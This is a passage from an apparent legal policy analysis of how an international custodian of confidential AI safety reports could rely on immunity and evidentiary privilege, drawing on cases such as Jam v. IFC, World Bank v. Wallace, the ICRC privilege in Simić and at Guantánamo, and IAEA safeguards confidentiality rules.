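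The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. The Act gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, and the majority took this to mean whatever immunity foreign governments have at any given time. Since 1976, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has let people sue foreign governments in some circumstances, including over commercial activity with a close enough connection to the United States. Perkins and Pei (2019) describe the decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* as a reversal of decades of precedent.

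The residents still lost. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that their complaint was essentially about how the plant was built and run in India. The decisions in Washington had provided money, but would not have been wrongful without the plant. The commercial exception therefore did not apply. The Supreme Court declined in April 2022 to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had already criticised the trial judge's similar reasoning, under which the exception seemed to cover only conduct entirely within the United States.

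*Jam* concerned the clause on suits and judicial process. The inviolability of archives is in a separate clause, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* concludes that the decision did not affect it. A developer might therefore be able to sue a custodian in the United States and still have no right to see its files.

American law judges whether an activity is commercial by its nature, whatever its purpose. Charging developers to store confidential reports would probably count as commercial, even if the custodian did it to serve the public. A developer would have a plausible case if staff in a San Francisco office carelessly leaked its report, but the reasoning in *Jam* would favour the custodian if the leak happened in Geneva.

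The risk from criminal investigations is less settled. In a 2023 case about the Turkish state-owned bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court held that the 1976 Act does not protect foreign states and their companies from criminal prosecution. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the ruling may also apply to organisations whose immunity comes only from the 1945 Act, although their protection from searches and the inviolability of their archives could still limit what prosecutors obtain.

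A treaty can give broader immunity than the 1945 Act. The UN, for example, kept nearly absolute immunity after *Jam* because of the 1946 Convention. But in *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that the immunity clause in the World Health Organization's constitution had no direct effect in American courts without implementing legislation. A custodian seeking this broader immunity would need either a treaty worded so that American judges could apply it directly or an Act of Congress implementing it.

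### Investigation files: *World Bank Group v. Wallace*

The closest precedent for a custodian's files comes from Canada. World Bank investigators looked into allegations that representatives of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, planned to bribe officials in Bangladesh for a contract on the $2.9 billion Padma bridge. They shared some of their information with the Canadian police, who used it to get permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors then charged four men, who asked for the Bank's records to challenge the wiretaps. The trial judge ordered two senior Bank investigators to appear in court and produce documents.

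In *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside an order for the World Bank to produce documents. The Bank's founding agreements make its archives inviolable, and the court read "archives" to mean the entire collection of stored documents, including current investigation files. It held that inviolability barred compelled production as well as search and seizure.

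The accused had argued that the Bank gave up its immunity by helping the police. The judges held that sharing some documents did not remove immunity from the rest. The investigators' personal immunity could end only if the Bank expressly waived it, and the immunity of the archives could not be waived at all. The Bank could still choose to give someone a copy of a document, but the archive's immunity no longer covered that copy once it left the Bank.

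The ruling is encouraging for a custodian that wants to warn governments. The custodian could send the British authorities a two-page alert about a dangerous model without giving a Canadian court access to the evidence behind it. But the ruling binds only Canadian courts. The judges also held that the accused would have lost even if the Bank had no immunity, because they had not shown that its records were likely to help their challenge to the wiretaps. The court therefore did not have to decide whether an archive remains inviolable when it holds a document that might clear an innocent person.

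### Documents that reach outsiders: *Shearson Lehman v. Maclaine Watson (No 2)*

The International Tin Council was a London-based organisation of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in October 1985, leaving large debts. In the lawsuits that followed between metal traders, some parties wanted to use Tin Council documents they held as evidence. The council intervened to stop them, relying on British law that gave its official archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, the council said that outsiders had stolen the documents, secretly copied them, or obtained them by bribing or deceiving its staff.

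The House of Lords decided the case in December 1987. It held that a document stopped being part of the archive once the council, or an employee with actual or apparent authority, had passed it to a member government or another outsider. A document taken without authority remained protected, and an English court should not let the thief, or anyone who received the document from the thief, use it as evidence.

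Later judges have limited the protection of leaked documents. In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the UK Supreme Court allowed the use of an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks because nothing showed that it had come from the archive of the US embassy in London. Lord Mance added that wide publication would have ended the cable's protection in any case. A custodian might therefore be unable to keep its files out of court once they had appeared on the internet, even if it could prove that a hacker had stolen them.

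*Shearson Lehman* would matter most in a custodian's everyday work, because international organisations routinely circulate papers to their members. If an AI custodian sent the August report to twenty governments, there would be twenty copies outside its archive, and who could see each one would depend on the receiving government's own law. If officials had to take copies away, the custodian's treaty could provide that any copy lent to them remained the custodian's property and part of its archive, but this would help only in countries that had joined the treaty.

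### Applying these rules to a custodian

Which states belong to a custodian matters more than where it is based. For the August report, the most important member would be the United States. If it did not join, Swiss immunity would still have some value, because Swiss authorities responding to a request for legal assistance from American prosecutors could not search archives that Switzerland had agreed to treat as inviolable.

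Under the 1946 Convention, the UN Secretary-General has a right and a duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The Secretary-General judges whether both conditions apply. If a custodian had a similar rule, a powerful member would have only one person to press for a waiver, perhaps by threatening to cut the custodian's funding. Requiring several people from different countries to agree would make this harder. It would also slow justified waivers, for instance when an employee had sold secrets and police needed colleagues to testify.

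Even full immunity would not protect the original that the developer keeps. It also would not stop a government from retaliating by other means, as the United States has done by imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

### The objection that immunity denies people justice

Immunity can prevent an injured person from suing the organisation that caused the harm. It can also keep evidence from someone who is suing or defending a case against somebody else. For example, an employee who had reported a danger might be unable to sue for compensation if the custodian carelessly revealed her name. A hospital suing a developer after an AI system attacked its network might be unable to obtain the custodian's analysis of what the developer had known.

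The usual view is that an organisation should offer the employee its own way of settling claims. The European Court of Human Rights examined this in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Outside firms had placed two British computer programmers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, where they worked for more than a decade. When the work ended, they argued that German law had made them employees of the agency. The German courts refused to hear the case because the agency was immune.

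The European judges found no violation of the men's right to a court. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sought damages from the firms that had placed them. In a case that ended in 2009, Belgian courts applied the same principle and refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal procedure for staff disputes was not independent enough. Switzerland is bound by the same human-rights convention, so a custodian in Geneva without a fair claims procedure could find its immunity challenged there.

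This safeguard has limits. Section 29 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to provide ways of settling private claims against it, but the UN offered no such procedure to victims of the cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers brought to Haiti in 2010, which killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity while ignoring section 29, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. The European court had also accepted the UN's immunity in 2013, in a case brought by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no other way to sue the UN. That decision depended heavily on the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security, which a custodian of AI reports would not share.

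An internal complaints office may not be enough either. The IFC's own ombudsman criticised its supervision of the Tata Mundra plant in 2013 but could not award the residents compensation. To answer this objection credibly, a custodian would need outside arbitrators who could make binding awards, and insurance or a reserve to cover those awards.

A harder problem is that immunity can keep evidence from defendants. In *Wallace*, the Canadian civil-liberties group BCCLA argued that the Bank should not be able to start a prosecution with its findings and then withhold files that might help the accused. It asked the court to treat the Bank's cooperation with police as an implied waiver of immunity, but the court refused. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) warned that people charged after a World Bank investigation would be unlikely to get its details,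 which could make it much harder to challenge the investigation's fairness. In 2017 an Ontario judge threw out the wiretap evidence in the *Wallace* case, finding that the application for it had rested on rumour and speculation, and acquitted the three remaining defendants. Although they won without the Bank's files, defendants in other cases might not be able to.

The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International defended the immunity because it protects whistleblowers, according to McMillan's *Foreign Corruption*. This argument is also persuasive for a custodian of AI safety information, because some of the evidence litigants want would never exist without a promise of secrecy. National laws already accept a similar trade-off. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit, though the underlying facts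 remain available. But Congress set that rule and can change it, whereas an international organisation largely decides for itself what a court may see from its archive.

The hospital could usually tolerate the loss, because it could demand the developer's own logs and question the developer's engineers. The argument for secrecy is much weaker when someone faces prison and the custodian may have evidence of their innocence.

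In the International Criminal Court's first trial, prosecutors of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga had more than 200 documents that might have helped his defence. Most came from the UN, and the prosecutors had promised to keep all of them confidential. In June 2008 the judges halted the trial because they could not examine the documents themselves. The UN and the other providers then agreed to let the judges see them, and the trial opened in January 2009.

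A custodian could adopt a similar rule from the beginning. When a criminal defendant makes a specific and plausible request, the custodian would let a judge read the file in private, with informants' names removed. Some employees might trust the custodian less, since a detailed account can identify its author even without a name. Losing some trust seems reasonable to avoid a wrongful conviction, provided the custodian tells employees about the rule before they speak.

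## The Red Cross privilege against giving evidence

Immunity lets a custodian refuse a court's order, but it may not stop a former analyst who wants to testify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) claims that no court may use what its staff learn at work without the ICRC's consent, even if the person who learned it wants to testify. An international tribunal accepted this claim in 1999, but a US military judge rejected it in 2013. The US ruling matters more to a custodian that expects demands from American courts.

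### Why the ICRC keeps quiet

Private citizens founded the ICRC in Geneva in 1863, and it is still a private association under Swiss law. Its governing body consists of 15 to 25 Swiss nationals, who choose new members. But states have given it official tasks, and Debuf (2016), in *Tools to do the job*, describes it as a hybrid of a private body and an international organisation. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, allow ICRC delegates to visit prisoners of war and interview them without witnesses. In civil wars, the Conventions entitle the ICRC only to offer its services, and either side can refuse.

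The ICRC explains why it keeps what it learns confidential in a memorandum, *The ICRC's privilege of non-disclosure of confidential information* (2016). A prison commander who thinks a visitor may later testify for the prosecution will probably keep the visitor out. Delegates who are let in report their findings only to the responsible authority and try to persuade it to change. ICRC staff also travel through war zones without armed guards, so their safety depends partly on fighters believing that they are not collecting evidence. Employees sign a pledge of discretion that still binds them after they leave.

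Nobody can be sure that testimony would have these effects. The ICRC told the judges in 1999 that it could not fully verify its prediction, because it had not been giving evidence. The best support comes from Charles Allen, a senior Pentagon lawyer whose government runs prisons. He told a court in New York in 2005 that governments would probably restrict or deny the ICRC's access if it publicly disclosed details of detention. The ICRC attached his statement to its *Motion of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2013) in the Guantánamo case.

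Silence can also harm the ICRC, which faced harsh condemnation for saying so little during the Holocaust. It now sometimes speaks publicly about major and repeated violations if it thinks this will not damage its work, but it keeps these statements general and does not name individuals.

### The *Simić* decision

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, considered the ICRC's claim in *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999). Prosecutors had charged five men over crimes in Bosanski Šamac, a town in northern Bosnia. They wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter who had accompanied delegates to detention sites and to an exchange of civilians. He had approached the prosecutors himself, and they considered his evidence important to proving some of the accused guilty.

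The prosecutors argued that judges should decide each case separately and exclude such a witness only in exceptional circumstances. They proposed seven measures to hide that an ICRC employee had testified. The ICRC replied that the content of his evidence would reveal where it came from, and that even a rumour of cooperation would damage trust.

In their decision of 27 July 1999, the judges first considered whether the interpreter's information belonged to him or to the ICRC. They found that it belonged to the ICRC because he had learned it while performing official duties. The ICRC could therefore object to its disclosure, even though he was willing to testify. It could not have objected if he had seen the same events in his private life.

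The judges then turned to the Geneva Conventions, which do not mention testimony. They reasoned that states had given the ICRC a task and must have meant it to have the means to carry it out. It needed access to prisons, which depended on trust, and that trust depended on its staff not testifying. They concluded that by joining the Conventions, states had accepted an obligation not to disclose the ICRC's information in legal proceedings.

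They also found a rule of customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. They cited the 188 ratifications of the Geneva Conventions as evidence of that belief. For evidence of practice, they cited states' dealings with the ICRC, including agreements that exempted its staff from testifying. Three ICRC delegates had given written answers to defence questions at Nuremberg in 1946, but the organisation had consistently refused to testify about later conflicts.

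Two of the three judges, Patrick Robinson and Mohamed Bennouna, concluded that this rule left them nothing to balance. They ruled that the interpreter could not testify, however important the evidence was and whatever protective measures were used.

Judge David Hunt agreed with the result but doubted that the protection was absolute. States had promised not to make ICRC staff testify in national courts, he wrote, but it was "an enormous step" to assume that they had also meant international criminal courts, which hardly existed when they adopted the Conventions. He thought judges might need the final say if, for example, an ICRC employee's evidence was vital to prove an accused person innocent, or to prove guilt in an exceptionally important trial. Hunt would have weighed the need for the evidence against the risk to the ICRC, and expected the need to outweigh the risk only rarely. In this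 case he thought the balance clearly favoured the ICRC.

The majority's reading of the Conventions seems reasonable, but its finding that the privilege is customary law is weaker. A state can ratify a treaty that gives the ICRC access to prisoners without taking a view on whether a former ICRC interpreter may testify. Hunt doubted the privilege in international courts but accepted that the agreements might be evidence of an absolute rule in national courts, which is where a custodian of AI safety information would most need the privilege.

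### Rule 73 and the status agreements

States later wrote the privilege into the rules of the International Criminal Court (ICC). More than 100 states took part in the negotiations, and according to the ICRC's memorandum, no other organisation received the same protection. Three parts of Rule 73 provide most of the protection.

- Sub-rule 4 makes any information the ICRC acquired through its work privileged, and covers testimony by present and former staff. The privilege ends if the ICRC waives it or, after consultations, does not object in writing. It also does not cover what the ICRC has published.
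- Sub-rule 5 allows the court to use the same evidence from someone else, provided that person acquired it independently of the ICRC.
- Sub-rule 6 requires the court to consult the ICRC if it decides that some information is of great importance to a case. They must consider how relevant it is, whether another source has it, the interests of justice and of victims, and the work of both institutions.

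A guard who saw a beating can therefore testify about it, even if he also described it to an ICRC delegate. But the delegate's report stays inadmissible even if someone leaks it. Embassy cables have weaker protection in Britain, where the Supreme Court let litigants use one that WikiLeaks had published.

The independent-source clause would suit an AI custodian, because a court could still obtain the developer's original of the August report. The clause would not be enough if the developer had deposited its only copy. To cover that case, the custodian's treaty could also deny the privilege to any document that the depositor had a legal duty to keep.

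In national courts, the ICRC relies mainly on status agreements, which are treaties with individual governments. By April 2015 it had privileges and immunities in 103 countries, 95 through such agreements and eight through domestic legislation. It was negotiating with 13 more. Many of the agreements expressly exempt its staff from giving evidence. The agreement with Croatia, for example, provides that members of the delegation "shall not be called as witnesses", and Russia, Belgium and Rwanda accepted similar terms.

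Recent agreements also cover reports that the government holds. The state promises not to show them to anyone but the intended recipient, and not to permit their use in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. Such a clause would help with the problem the International Tin Council had when its papers reached member governments. A custodian that sent a warning to the British authorities would have a treaty promise that the warning would not be used as evidence, though Britain might have to put the promise into domestic law.

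The ICRC's position in the United States is less secure. For several years the State Department refused to treat it as an international organisation. Congress then amended the International Organizations Immunities Act to let the president extend the Act's protections to the ICRC, and Ronald Reagan did so in June 1988. Neither the amendment nor Reagan's order mentioned a privilege against giving evidence.

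### The refusal at Guantánamo

The ICRC has visited prisoners at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay since 2002. The prisoners included Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and four other men whom the United States charged over the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2013 their lawyers asked a military commission, a special court for wartime offences, to make the government produce its correspondence with the ICRC about the men's conditions. The lawyers hoped to use the correspondence to argue against death sentences. The prosecution had prompted the request by arguing that the lawyers did not need to monitor conditions because the ICRC already visited regularly.

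Prosecutors first called the reports irrelevant, then accepted that the defence could have any that proved relevant. By then the ICRC had intervened, arguing that customary international law gave it an absolute privilege and was part of the common law that American courts apply. Its lawyer, Matthew MacLean, told a hearing that confidentiality was its main way of getting into places nobody else could reach, PBS reported. Cheryl Bormann, a lawyer for one of the accused, asked the judge to balance the ICRC's tradition against "somebody's life", according to the News Tribune.

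Lawfare reported that the judge, Colonel James Pohl, also wondered why the ICRC should be able to choose which Defense Department officials could read its reports. An AI custodian could face the same challenge. If it had shown the August report to a British regulator and three outside researchers, an American judge might ask why a defendant could not see it too.

Pohl ruled against the ICRC on 6 November 2013. Dvaladze's *United States of America, Military Commissions Trial Judiciary, Guantanamo Bay, Cuba* reproduces much of the order. Under the commission's rules, a privilege had to come from the Constitution, an Act of Congress, the rules themselves, or common-law principles that federal courts generally recognised in criminal trials. Pohl found no basis for one in any of these. Congress had given the ICRC immunities but no evidentiary privilege. Federal courts had kept its reports from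 the public under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but that exemption did not prevent disclosure to a defendant. He knew of no national court that had recognised a specific privilege for the ICRC.

He also thought the international decisions were inconsistent. He cited Hunt's doubts and noted that a 2002 ICTY appeal decision, on which the ICRC relied, had mentioned *Simić* only in passing in a case about a war correspondent. The Rwanda tribunal had described the privilege approvingly in 2005, but the witness in that case had not worked for the ICRC, so the tribunal did not have to apply the privilege.

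Pohl then considered the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's four-part test for privileges. The first three parts concern the confidential relationship between the parties and its value to society, and he found these weighed heavily in the ICRC's favour. The fourth compares the harm of disclosure with its benefit to the case. On this part, he stressed that the accused before him could be executed, whereas those in *Simić* and the later cases had faced imprisonment.

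Pohl ordered prosecutors to deliver all the correspondence about the ICRC's work at Guantánamo to the court without reading it, so that he could review it privately and under seal before deciding whether the defence could have it. According to *Mr. al Baluchi's Motion to Compel Communications* (Connell, Thomas, Pradhan and colleagues, 2019), the Pentagon claimed a separate privilege for government information, but after his review Pohl decided that the defence was entitled to the communications, except for the ICRC's recommendations. He ordered the government to produce them to the parties under seal.

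Just Security's *Should ICRC Reports on Detainee Visits be Turned Over* (2013), by a former member of the ICRC's legal staff, describes the argument from customary law as a close call. The ICRC had not shown Pohl any national court decision in its favour, or any specific statement by states that its records were confidential. But the absence of national rulings might only mean that nobody had tried to make an ICRC delegate testify, and the ICC's rule was good evidence of what states thought. The article adds that the ICRC's brief did not rely on its status agreements, and that a promise by the United States to keep ICRC reports out of court, if one existed, would have been a stronger argument.

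Pohl's view that Rule 73 seemed to let the court balance interests, as Hunt had proposed, is also open to question. The rule does require the court and the ICRC to discuss those interests, but the information remains privileged if the ICRC still objects in writing.

The order does not bind the federal courts that would hear a dispute over an FTC demand. Its reasoning would still help the FTC, because those courts also develop privileges from the common law. A custodian would find it even harder than the ICRC did to find earlier decisions supporting a privilege.

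Disclosure under seal did not end the ICRC's access to Guantánamo, which is some evidence about the harm it did. Delegates were still visiting in 2023. But the US government valued these visits because they made the prison look more legitimate, and a government with less to gain might have reacted differently. If an armed group refused the ICRC entry because of Pohl's order, it would not have to give that reason.

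### Absolute or qualified?

Berman (2005), in *In Pursuit of Accountability*, argues that the ICRC needs only a qualified privilege in international criminal courts, not an absolute one. A qualified privilege lets the court order disclosure if its need for the evidence is great enough. She compares ICRC delegates with war correspondents, who also depend on the trust of people in conflicts but received a much weaker privilege from the ICTY. Under the test she proposes for both, a witness would have to give evidence if the court found that it concerned a core issue in the case and that no other source could provide it.

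In *ICRC Privilege in Canada*, by contrast, Brannagan and Waters (2015) find strong evidence that customary international law protects the ICRC from having to testify in national courts as well, because its mandate requires it to work confidentially. Customary international law is part of Canadian common law, so they think Canadian judges should recognise the privilege, although they admit that it may be hard to reconcile with Canada's rules of evidence.

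Berman's comparison is a useful reminder that not every organisation doing delicate work needs complete silence. But a correspondent who loses one source can usually find another, while a prisoner whom the ICRC can no longer visit may have no other visitors. Her test also makes the promise of confidentiality uncertain, because a detaining authority would have to guess, before admitting a delegate, whether a court would later find the delegate's evidence essential.

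In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which concerned a police officer's conversations with her therapist, the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. It refused to let judges weigh the need for the evidence in each case, because patients would then not know in advance whether their words would stay private. That reasoning would help a custodian of AI safety information that wanted employees to talk to it. However, the Court also relied on the fact that all fifty states already recognised some form of the privilege.

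Berman's test would give an AI custodian the least protection for information that only it had, even though holding such information is the main reason for having a custodian abroad. A court would be less likely to make the custodian disclose the August report, but only because it could get the report from the developer.

A better rule would protect different types of records to different degrees. An employee's identity could have an absolute privilege in civil and regulatory cases, because a person deciding whether to speak needs to know whether her name will stay secret. Criminal cases would need an exception for private review by a judge, as in the Lubanga trial. The custodian's technical analysis could have a qualified privilege, because companies and governments can tolerate more uncertainty than an engineer who might lose her career.

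### Wigmore's test applied to an AI custodian

Wigmore would recognise a privilege only if four conditions held.

1. The people involved communicated in confidence, expecting that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. Their relationship could not work properly without that confidence.
3. The community believes that the relationship deserves strong encouragement.
4. Disclosure would do more harm to the relationship than good to the court's decision.

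Canadian courts apply these conditions case by case when someone claims a new privilege. American federal courts have more freedom, but a judge may still use the conditions to organise the argument, as the Guantánamo order illustrates. A custodian's chance of being granted a privilege would depend heavily on which of its records a court wanted.

An employee's call to the custodian about a hidden test result would satisfy the first condition if the custodian had promised confidentiality before she spoke. The August report would be less likely to satisfy it, because the developer wrote it to help its engineers repair a fault and only later sent a copy to Geneva. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that giving existing papers to a lawyer does not protect them if the client would have had to produce them. A court would probably take the same view of papers deposited with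 the custodian. The custodian's questions about the report, and the developer's answers, would be easier to protect because they were confidential from the start.

The second condition requires evidence that the relationship needs secrecy from courts, and events in 2026 suggest that it doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR and other outside evaluators access to sensitive material under contracts that create no privilege, so a judge could reasonably conclude that a contract is enough. The custodian could answer that these arrangements began before anyone knew how far the FTC would go, and that developers might share less after its investigation of METR. This is plausible but so far only a prediction, and unlike the ICRC, the custodian would have no affidavits from decades of fieldwork.

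The custodian has a stronger argument for a privilege when its sources are employees. They risk losing their jobs, and OpenAI's terms make it hard for its staff to approach Apollo's assessors in private. Even so, a court might suggest that the custodian let people report anonymously, since it would then have no names to protect. But anonymous reports are harder to check.

The ICRC could satisfy the third condition by pointing to treaties that every state has ratified. A custodian would have to show that the community wanted people to tell a foreign body about AI dangers in secret. There is some evidence that American lawmakers prefer them to tell the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not protect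 reports to an international custodian. An Act of Congress approving the custodian would change this, and could create the privilege directly.

On the fourth condition, the type of case would matter as much as the type of record. Suppose the FTC demanded the custodian's assessment of whether a developer had handled the August incident responsibly. The custodian could argue that its analysts would write less candidly if they expected regulators to read their work. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), where the university wanted to withhold confidential assessments of a professor who alleged discrimination after it denied her tenure. The Court was not convinced that disclosure would seriously damage candour, and it declined to create a privilege that Congress had not provided.

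In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an appeals court for the western states also ordered a cruise company to disclose routine safety reviews to an injured seaman. It reasoned that companies want to avoid accidents and lawsuits, so they have good reason to review their safety even if the reviews may be disclosed. A judge in San Francisco could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer's incident reports. The argument is weaker for employees, who may gain nothing personally from reporting a danger.

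If a defendant faced prison, the benefit of disclosure would be much greater, as it was for Pohl because of the death penalty. The custodian's case for withholding information would therefore be strongest against a civil demand for the name of an employee who had reported a danger, when investigators could establish the facts from company records. It would be weakest against a defendant's request for a technical analysis that might show that an AI system, not the defendant, had carried out an attack.

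### What the custodian would not have

An AI custodian would lack the treaty mandate on which the *Simić* judges based their decision. The judges could infer a right to silence only because states had already asked the ICRC to visit prisoners. A group of friendly governments could write a mandate for an AI custodian, but judges would have little basis for applying it to a country that had not joined. The ICRC's status has also developed slowly, through more than 150 years of work and several decades in which states could see it refuse to testify, whereas an AI custodian would need its privilege on its first day, before it had any record.

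States have also taken care not to let others use the ICRC as a precedent. In 1990 the UN General Assembly made the ICRC an observer, a status it had previously given only to intergovernmental bodies and other public entities. Italy, which introduced the proposal for more than 130 sponsors, said that it should not become a precedent for other private organisations, and the United States and India made the same point. Debuf notes that Australia later drafted its law on the ICRC's immunities so that it could not accidentally cover anyone else. The Rwanda tribunal repeated a statement from *Simić* that recognising the ICRC's privilege did not "open the floodgates" to other organisations.

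The ICRC's argument that it needs confidentiality to gain access is harder to apply to AI developers. A government can order a developer on its territory to admit inspectors and punish it for refusing, but no court can make an armed group open its prison to the ICRC. So where an American developer faces an American regulator, a custodian could not plausibly claim that nobody would learn of the dangers without its promise of confidentiality.

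The custodian could make that argument more convincingly about developers in other countries. American authorities have little power to inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to let a custodian in if its findings could become evidence in an American lawsuit. The Chinese government could refuse permission for the same reason. The custodian's access would then depend on confidentiality, much as the ICRC's does. Its strongest claim to a privilege in American courts might therefore concern information about Chinese AI systems, though American politicians might be especially reluctant to let it keep such information from them.

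The custodian's silence also conflicts with its other work. The ICRC tells the authority that runs a prison what is wrong there, and usually tells nobody else. But a custodian of AI safety information might have to warn hospitals or foreign governments about a developer's model. Each warning could lead to an investigation of the developer and give it a reason to say less next time. The custodian could leave out the developer's name, much as the ICRC avoids naming individuals in public, but this would help only when defenders did not need to know which model was attacking them.

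The ICRC's legal texts would still be useful as models for drafting a custodian's treaty. The treaty could bar courts from calling present or former staff as witnesses, protect the custodian's reports after governments receive them, and allow evidence from independent sources. It could also require a court to consult the custodian before seeking important information from it. These provisions would not stop theft. Hackers broke into ICRC data in 2022 despite its legal protections.

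For use in American courts, the treaty should be accompanied by an Act of Congress that uses the word "privilege" and specifies whether it covers documents, testimony and former staff. The ICRC had a statute, an executive order and a favourable statement from the Pentagon, and Pohl still found that no American law gave it the right to keep its reports out of a trial.

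## How the IAEA keeps nuclear safeguards information confidential

Unlike the ICRC, which usually reports only to the authority it visits, the IAEA has to use one government's secrets to reassure other governments, including that government's enemies. A custodian that reported on AI systems to several states would face the same problem.

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise to declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. Each signs an agreement based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153 (INFCIRC stands for "information circular"). Most have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which requires them to provide more information and give inspectors access to more places. These protocols are based on a 1997 model, INFCIRC/540, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

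### From the plant to the Board of Governors

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allows the IAEA to require only the minimum information it needs for safeguards. If a state is building a uranium enrichment plant and wants to keep its centrifuge design secret, the agency still has to know where uranium enters and leaves the plant and how the operator measures it, but it does not normally need to know how to build the centrifuges.

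The Additional Protocol greatly increased the minimum information a state must give the IAEA. The state must also supply its plans for the next ten years, a map of each nuclear site, and a general description of every building on it, and must report exports of certain equipment every quarter. A leak from the agency could therefore reveal far more about a country's nuclear industry today than in 1972.

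If the agency needs to see a sensitive drawing, paragraph 8 lets the state ask it to examine the drawing on the state's premises. The agency then keeps no copy, but the drawing has to stay available in case inspectors want to look again.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, explains how this works for American companies in *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. A company submitting information to the NRC can ask it not to send a particular document to the IAEA, but must give its reasons when it asks. The NRC weighs those reasons against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it agrees to the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can readily examine the document.

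Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a company can also propose a special "material balance area" around a sensitive manufacturing step to keep inspectors away from it. Inspectors measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves the area, so they can check for missing material without watching the process.

Examining a drawing without copying it protects well against leaks from the agency, because the agency has no copy to steal. However, the state where the drawing is kept can still get access to it. If an AI custodian's analysts read the August incident report at the developer's office in San Francisco, for example, the FTC could still demand the report from the developer.

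The agency also depends on the state to produce the same drawing next time. An AI custodian could check that a file was unchanged by taking away its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone altered the file, the code would no longer match. The hash of a long report would reveal practically nothing about its contents.

A state has some control over which inspectors visit its nuclear plants. Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector, and the Director General must give the state the person's name, nationality and qualifications. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not object within three months is considered to have accepted the inspector. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency's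 work.

The power to reject individual inspectors helps a state keep out people it suspects of spying, but the state can also use it to weaken inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, condemned the decision and said it removed about a third of the core group of inspectors working on enrichment in Iran. An AI custodian that let governments reject its analysts would have to expect similar rejections, and would need enough specialists of different nationalities to replace the people rejected.

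Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for "managed access" when IAEA inspectors visit a site. The state might cover a control panel or keep inspectors on an agreed route, to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon. These measures must not prevent the IAEA from establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Article 14 requires the IAEA to take account of sensitive information when it sends data from the site to its headquarters.

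Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the IAEA from giving safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. Staff may receive the information they need for their safeguards duties, and the Board may receive specific information, but only as far as the agency's work requires.

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. This duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector who finds evidence of a hidden programme can report it to superiors. Staff may not take instructions from outside the Agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

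Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. The regime must cover how staff handle information, their conditions of employment, and what happens after a suspected breach. The Board approves and periodically reviews it. Iran summarises the regime's contents in a complaint that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954, *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The Board endorsed the regime in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement. A state can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency cannot then declassify it without that state's consent. Staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave.

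Confidentiality conflicts most directly with the agency's purpose at the Board. If the Board concludes that the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Board members will want to see evidence before they vote on doing so. Up to 34 other governments then hold the confidential information, and the agency has little power to punish any that reveal it.

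Under the model agreement, the agency can publish only summarised information about nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A state that thinks the agency has broken these rules can ask the Board to consider the matter. If negotiation fails, either side can generally take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. This process could be a model for the claims procedure that a custodian with immunity would need.

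### What the chemical weapons treaty adds

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military and commercial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Commercial chemistry is highly competitive, and the negotiators wrote more of the rules on secrecy into the treaty itself, in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

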